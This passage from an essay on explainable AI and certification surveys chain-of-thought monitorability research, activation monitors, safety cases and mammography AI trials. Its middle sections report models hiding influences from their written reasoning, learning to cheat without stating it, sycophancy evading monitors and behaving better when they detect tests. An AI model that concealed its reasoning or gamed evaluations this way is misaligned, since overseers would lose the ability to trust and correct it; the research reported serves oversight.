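A monitor needs only a signal that reliably accompanies the danger, as smoke accompanies fire, but an engineer who wants to repair the model has to find what causes the behaviour. The monitor's builder must also recheck the signal after each retraining, because a signal that the network does not use can disappear without any change in behaviour.

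### SHAP on autoencoder features

Intervening on tens of thousands of features takes a lot of computing, so an attribution method that could pick out the important ones would be useful. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested SHAP in October 2026 on GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters.

Xie and Al-Moubayed split the activations of one layer of a language model into 32,768 features. They trained two probes, a weighted sum and a small neural network, to judge from these features whether a film review was positive. They then used SHAP to assign each feature a share of the probe's output. They also steered 116 features one at a time and measured how far each shifted the language model's preference between the words "wonderful" and "awful".

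The table compares the two rankings of features. A correlation of 1 means the rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. Importance is the size of a feature's effect, and direction is which of the two words that effect favours.

| Scores compared with the measured effects | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, weighted-sum probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |
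| Integrated gradients, neural-network probe | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Weights of the weighted-sum probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP's correlations for importance are modest and unlikely to be due to chance, but its correlations for direction are statistically indistinguishable from zero. A developer who used SHAP to decide whether a feature pushed the model towards "awful" would have done about as well by guessing, and better by reading the weights of the simpler probe.

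Attribution methods agreed with one another much more closely, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right about the language model.

In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, the attributions ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one about 79% of the time. When they deleted the one word that expressed the opinion, the attributions did so 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. That would be a serious weakness at the plant, where the danger may be a safety check missing from the operators' log.

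These results come from one small model and one easy task. SHAP explained the probes, not GPT-2, and a probe may use the features differently from GPT-2, so the probes may account for some of the mismatch. Anyone who applies SHAP to a probe to learn about the underlying model takes the same risk.

### Written reasoning as a model's own explanation

Many recent language models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. An operator can read it as the model's explanation of itself, and a second language model can scan it for signs of misbehaviour.

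Unlike a heatmap, a language model's written reasoning is part of its calculation. The model produces each word from the words already written, so a long calculation may depend on intermediate results in the text. But the model can also carry out steps without writing them down, or write plausible steps that had no influence on the answer.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so an accurate account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%. An operator who read the reasoning to learn why the answer had changed would usually have missed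 the cause.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) builds on this kind of test but sets a less demanding standard. A model is monitorable if a monitor can predict some property of its behaviour, such as whether it cheated. The reasoning can omit a great deal and still meet this standard if it contains enough clues.

In OpenAI's 13 evaluations, monitors that read the model's reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only its actions and answers. Longer reasoning usually helped the monitors. A smaller model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it needed more computation. Asking the model afterwards whether it had done anything suspicious also helped, mainly because of the new reasoning it wrote, which was more informative than its direct reply.

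Results varied by topic, and monitorability was very low on a task about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A sycophantic model advising plant operators might endorse a bad plan without revealing why in its written reasoning.

### What makes reasoning harder to monitor

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading laboratories, recommends investing in monitoring models' written reasoning but warns that this monitoring may be fragile. For example, if developers grade the reasoning during training, a model penalized for writing "I will cheat" may learn to cheat without writing it.

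OpenAI accidentally graded the chains of thought of some of its models during reinforcement learning. It found no clear loss of monitorability afterwards, though it could not exclude effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research said in an outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident had raised.

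OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., November 2026) examined more ordinary causes, using two indirect measures. The first was how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning. The second, controllability, was how well it can shape its written reasoning when told to. A model that is good at either has more scope to keep something out of the text.

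The first ability improved with some changes to network design and with lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Developers lower perplexity to make models more capable, and doing so also lets models do more work without writing it down.

Controllability could rise with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models. OpenAI's earlier results were more reassuring. It found in its 2025 evaluations that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability, and in a later study that controllability was low and fell with further training.

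Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, already describes a decrease in monitorability compared with earlier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) likewise reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

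Developers may be able to recover part of the lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage improved monitorability in all three models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. The training uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to evade one. The researchers have not yet shown that the method works at the scale of a leading commercial model.

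### Anthropic's change of course

If a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, there is more reason to read its activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason for a change in Anthropic's research. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

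Anthropic's team had long aimed to explain networks completely, by decomposing them into readable components and describing how these interact. It now prioritises work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey writes that concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The team also investigates past misbehaviour, including exploits that AI systems directed at real people and computer systems, because these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

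Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Not all researchers have become more pessimistic about full explanation. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire, that individual units are much more readable than researchers had believed. An early image network had almost no readable units in its last layer, but after ordinary design improvements, 99% to 100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the general claim a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, a certifier would still have to work out what millions of readable units do together.

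### What a safety case can use now

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases. For a model that advises a plant or a hospital, internals and written reasoning may currently be most useful for checking the other evidence.

Tests support a safety case only if the model behaves in service as it did in the tests. A model may behave better because it detects that it is being tested. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated its activations during 16 evaluations. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, more than 5% of the translations indicated awareness of a test in ten of the evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model had written nothing that indicated such awareness. In ordinary use,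 4% of translations indicated it too, so a rate just above 5% means little by itself. Better evidence that the translations measured something real is that they changed as predicted when the researchers steered the model's awareness or made the tests more realistic. A certifier should give less weight to good behaviour in a test where the rate is high.

The same tools can help investigators find the cause of a fault. Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian for no apparent reason, and translating its activations into text helped researchers trace the fault to badly formed training data. The developer can then correct the data and check whether the fault disappears.

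Monitors can also reduce the risk in service, but developers have to measure by how much. If the plant adviser makes a dangerous recommendation once in 1,000 answers, and a monitor that reads its reasoning catches 80% of these, one in 5,000 answers is dangerous and uncaught. A second monitor that reads the activations would lower the rate further only if it caught cases that the first one missed. Developers can measure this by planting dangerous recommendations, although planted failures may be easier to detect than real ones.

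One in 5,000 is far from what regulators require where a failure could be catastrophic. The absence of an alarm from a monitor also can't show that a model has no dangerous behaviour. For now, a plant could reasonably use such a model to suggest actions, with monitors as an additional safeguard. A relief valve that opens regardless of what the model recommends should still enforce the pressure limit.

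## Does a reliable model also need to be explainable?

Explanations have so far given certifiers little they can use as proof. This matters less if, as several philosophers have argued, a good performance record is enough by itself. Most of them write about medicine, where doctors often rely on treatments that nobody can fully explain.

### The case for reliability alone

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for over fifty years, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Patients benefited anyway, because doctors had good evidence that the drugs worked.

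A plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

Engineers usually understand causes better than doctors do. They can calculate from the properties of steel whether a bridge will hold, and they would be foolish to rely only on the record of similar bridges. Aircraft and power plants are more like bridges than like drugs. The comparison with medicine fits best when a network performs a task that nobody has a theory of, such as recognising a runway or a tumour in a picture.

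*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. On this view, a doctor who doesn't know how a program calculates chemotherapy doses may still trust it if it is reliable. Evidence of its reliability comes from comparing its results with known solutions and experimental data, checking that they are not an artefact of the model, looking at its past successes and failures, and asking experts.

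This view describes which evidence counts, but not how much of it is needed. Working correctly "most of the time" would be far too low a standard for a landing aid.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explaining a black box with a second program does not solve the problem, because the doctor then has to trust the second program. This is a fair objection to surrogates that nobody has checked, but it does not apply to a points score, which needs no second program. Durán and Jongsma first say that their view does not require transparency, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

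Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and can often achieve that purpose in other ways. An account of what happens inside a network may not justify its output. Pedeferri (2021) summarizes Krishnan's paper and quotes a comparison with someone who, when asked for their reasons, describes how their neurons are firing.

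*EIS II*, an essay on interpretability research, illustrates the point with an imagined image classifier that confuses people with gorillas. One engineer analyses the network and modifies it, but it then labels many gorillas as people. Another engineer, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contain very few images of black people. Adding more of these images and retraining the network mostly solves the problem.

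Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability. The argument works well for aims that people can measure directly, such as equal error rates for different groups. It works less well for very rare failures, because the obvious alternative to an explanation is a test record, and no test record is long enough to measure their rate.

### Are machines held to a higher standard than people?

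Nobody asks radiologists to describe what their brains do when they read a scan. They can give reasons, but may have thought of them only after making the judgement. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues as arguing that medical AI should not have to be more transparent than human decision-makers, and that nobody can effectively inspect human decisions. In *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024; XAI means explainable AI), an expert with a background in neuroscience similarly complains that the requirements for AI are stricter than any human could ever meet.

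There are good reasons to ask for different evidence about machines than about people. A network's systematic error can affect patients at every hospital that uses it, not just one radiologist's patients. People also have long experience of how other people fail. They expect a tired driver to react slowly, but they would not expect a single green pixel to make a network classify a red traffic light as green.

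Engineers can test a network on 100,000 old scans with known outcomes, but no radiologist could take a test that long. It is therefore unfair to require a network to explain every judgement when a radiologist doing the same job does not have to, but it is fair to require more evidence about when the network fails. The objection that networks are held to a double standard is even weaker in aviation, because a network on board usually does work that other software would otherwise do, and regulators already expect developers to justify every line of that software.

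### What a trial of 106,000 women showed

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is a good test of whether a model can be reliable enough to use without being explainable. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI.

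Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The program also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
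| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

Because the trial assigned women to AI-supported screening at random, it shows that AI support raised the detection rate in these clinics. This result holds whatever features the network responded to, even if some were spurious.

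The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result met their target. They would have needed roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%. Interval cancers affect about one woman in 600, which makes them far more common than aviation accidents.

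The trial also tested the network and radiologists together. At least one radiologist read each mammogram, so the results do not show that the network could safely read any of them alone.

Even with AI, screening missed about one cancer in five. A screening service can accept this because screening without AI missed more, but aviation's limit on catastrophic failures applies even to a system that is safer than the alternative. One expert in Fresz and colleagues' study thinks certifying AI requires a debate about whether regulators should judge it by whether using it is likely to reduce deaths and injuries, instead of by a fixed safety threshold.

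### Another scanner, another place, another version

The trial cannot show that the same benefit would appear with other equipment. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a different commercial program on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of scanner. The program scored each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the researchers calculated what would have happened if it had flagged every mammogram scoring above a threshold for further tests, without a radiologist.

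| Scanner | Cancers detected by radiologists | By AI, same threshold for all scanners | By AI, separate threshold for each scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 83.8% | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| GE | 95.2% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 94.3% | 65.7% | 77.1% |

The AI also flagged many more healthy women than the radiologists recalled, so the table is better for comparing scanners than for comparing radiologists with the AI. Only 35 women in the Philips group had cancer, so the true value of the 65.7% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 81%. But the AI's scores for Philips images were about ten points lower than for the others, even after Blum and colleagues allowed for age, breast density and other differences between the women.

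They found the problem by comparing scores, without looking inside the network. A likely cause is also outside the network, in the training data. The manufacturer told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic scanners. This supports Krishnan's argument that people can sometimes find a fault without interpreting the model. However, setting a separate threshold for each scanner recovered only part of the loss, and Blum and colleagues suggest that some scanners may have to be used without the AI.

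Performance can also change over time. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system at 12 British screening sites without letting it affect any woman's care. They had set its threshold using images from 2016, but the new images were from 2023. The AI flagged 11.3% of women for recall in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks, the researchers changed the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. It still ranked women by risk as well as before.

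Again, nobody needed an explanation of the network to notice the problem. But excess recalls show up within days, while a missed cancer may not be found for years. The figures also varied so much from week to week that a smaller shift would have been hard to detect.

Software updates raise the same question. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, and version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, over a year before Gommers and colleagues published their results. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 117,709 old Norwegian mammograms. The share of screen-detected cancers given the top score rose from 87.1% with version 1.7 to 93.5% with version 2.1.

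The new version was better overall, but not for every woman. Eleven of the 737 screen-detected cancers and 24 of the 200 interval cancers lost their top score, while 23 other interval cancers gained it. Under the Swedish rules, a mammogram that loses its top score is read by one radiologist instead of two. Larsen and colleagues were surprised that an update lowered the scores of some cancers, and the features of the tumours did not obviously explain the changes.

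A hospital can decide whether to install version 2.1 without knowing why these scores changed, because the archive shows that this version gains more than it loses. Knowing why would help the hospital predict which patients version 2.1 might do worse on, particularly if those patients or their scanners differ from the ones in the archive. All of Larsen and colleagues' images came from one type of Siemens scanner.

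### When does someone need to know how the model works?

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity matters when it may prevent people from ensuring that a model works in new settings or from combining its output well with a clinician's judgement. In the mammography studies, people dealt with new settings by checking scores and recall rates. This worked because they thought of comparing scanners and years, but a network may also fail for a reason nobody has thought of.

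A readable model can help people find such surprises. Caruana and colleagues could see the pneumonia model's asthma rule on a graph, whereas a trial might have exposed it only after patients had died.

People also often want explanations so they can investigate accidents, but good records may be enough to find the cause. For example, if a hospital had kept using Google's system with the 2016 threshold, an investigator could have traced the unnecessary recalls to that setting without examining the model's weights.

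If the cause lies in the network, the investigator can look for it by altering the recorded inputs. For example, removing the reflections from images of a wet road might show why a landing aid misidentified the road as a runway. This would explain only one failure, but it may be enough to choose a repair and test it on images of other wet roads.

An investigator may also have to say who was responsible. Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors can be responsible for using AI they do not fully understand, as they already are for using MRI scanners. The comparison is imperfect because some engineers understand how an MRI scanner makes its images, while nobody understands a large network that well. But it is reasonable to hold a hospital responsible for using a program on a scanner it was never tested with, even if nobody understands how the program works.

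### Are people owed reasons?

People can trust the same prediction and still disagree about what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a program that predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. One doctor may give antibiotics at once to be safe, while another may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply that they find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They begin with the difference between being justified in believing a prediction and being justified in acting on it.

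A doctor can tell the baby's parents much of what they need to know without explaining the network, including how often the program is right, what each treatment risks, and what happens if they wait. A patient should also know if a program ranks cancer treatments by how long people live, because that patient may care more about avoiding pain. Durán and Jongsma argue that lack of choice, not the program's opacity, threatens patients' autonomy, and they recommend that programs offer several suitable treatments.

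Sometimes people need a reason for an individual output. When Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran their study, the software of Britain's National Health Service required a reason for every recall, but the AI did not provide one. A recalled woman may only need to know which area looked suspicious, because further tests will show whether she has cancer. If a program ranks a patient too low for the last intensive care bed, no later test will correct the mistake. To challenge the ranking, the family would have to know what it was based on, and a false explanation could lead them to dispute something that had not affected it.

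This limits the usefulness of approximate explanations. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends understandable explanations even if they are incomplete and do not follow the network's own calculation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximations can help clinicians justify their decisions. That is reasonable if the clinician has independent grounds for the decision, but if the only grounds are the program's output, a made-up reason for that output does not justify the decision.

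Airline passengers, by contrast, do not need to know why a landing aid recognised a particular runway, but they are owed good evidence that the whole aircraft is safe.

### What certification experts say

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on explainable AI and certification between January and March 2024. The experts had used explanation methods successfully to find errors, check whether a model's behaviour was plausible and understand their data, but they saw little potential for such methods to give assurances of safety.

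Some expected explanations to have only a minor influence on certification. Others wanted to use them as one small piece of evidence, alongside tests and formal verification, because explanations help developers find dangerous faults early. Nearly all thought that explainability was not truly measurable, or that measuring it would at least require studies with users.

Two experts raised a practical problem. Certifiers normally check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard and assume that the evidence is correct. But a manufacturer could submit a wrong explanation without knowing it, so certifiers would have to examine how the manufacturer produced the explanation, which takes expertise that many of them may lack.

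The researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, so the interviews do not show how common these views are. Shanklin and colleagues later supported some of the experts' doubts by proving in 2026 that common measures of faithfulness can contradict one another. The best measures in Selbæk and Hammer's tests could usually detect a damaged explanation, but even an intact explanation does not prove that a model is safe.

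Some standards already give explanations a role. Fresz and colleagues note that the automotive standard ISO 21448 recommends analysing whether a network's decisions rest on relevant data. Developers can make this a pass-or-fail test. Failing it is a good reason to reject a network, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the network is reliable.

### What different tasks require

A regulator can approve a network without an explanation if a trial can measure the outcomes that matter and each error does limited harm. Breast cancer screening largely meets these conditions. The approval should name the software version, the scanners and the thresholds, since the evidence applies only to them. Before installing an update, a hospital can test it on old mammograms, then run it alongside the radiologists for a few weeks without showing them its results. A readable model that is equally accurate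 is still the better choice, as Rudin argues, because people may find faults in it that the trial missed.

When a single failure could be catastrophic and must be extremely rare, trials alone cannot show that a system is reliable enough. That requires knowledge of the system beyond its test record, but not necessarily an explanation of the network. For example, a proof about a car's brakes and monitor can show that the car can always stop in time, provided that the monitor can reliably detect obstacles.

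No such proof is available for a network that must recognise a runway during the final approach without an independent check. A complete and faithful explanation would be very valuable, but nobody can yet produce one. A poor explanation is not an acceptable substitute, so regulators should keep the network out of this role until engineers add an independent check or find better evidence.

If conditions keep changing, the answer depends on how quickly errors become visible. At the common threshold in Blum and colleagues' study, the AI would flag about 47 of 200 mammograms from a Siemens scanner but only 10 of 200 from a Philips scanner. A clinic that changed scanners could notice the difference within days and stop using the AI while it investigated. Finding out how many cancers the AI had missed would take much longer. In the study, the AI missed 12 cancers on the Philips scanner among 5,764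 mammograms collected over two years.

Monitoring is enough when there is an early warning sign that people can act on before much harm occurs. A self-driving car on an unfamiliar kind of road may give no such warning before it crashes, so its makers need to know beforehand which changes in the road, the weather or the camera would affect the network. They can learn some of this by varying each condition in a simulator, and explanations can suggest what to vary. For untested conditions, the car must be able to detect that it has left its operational design domain and stop safely.
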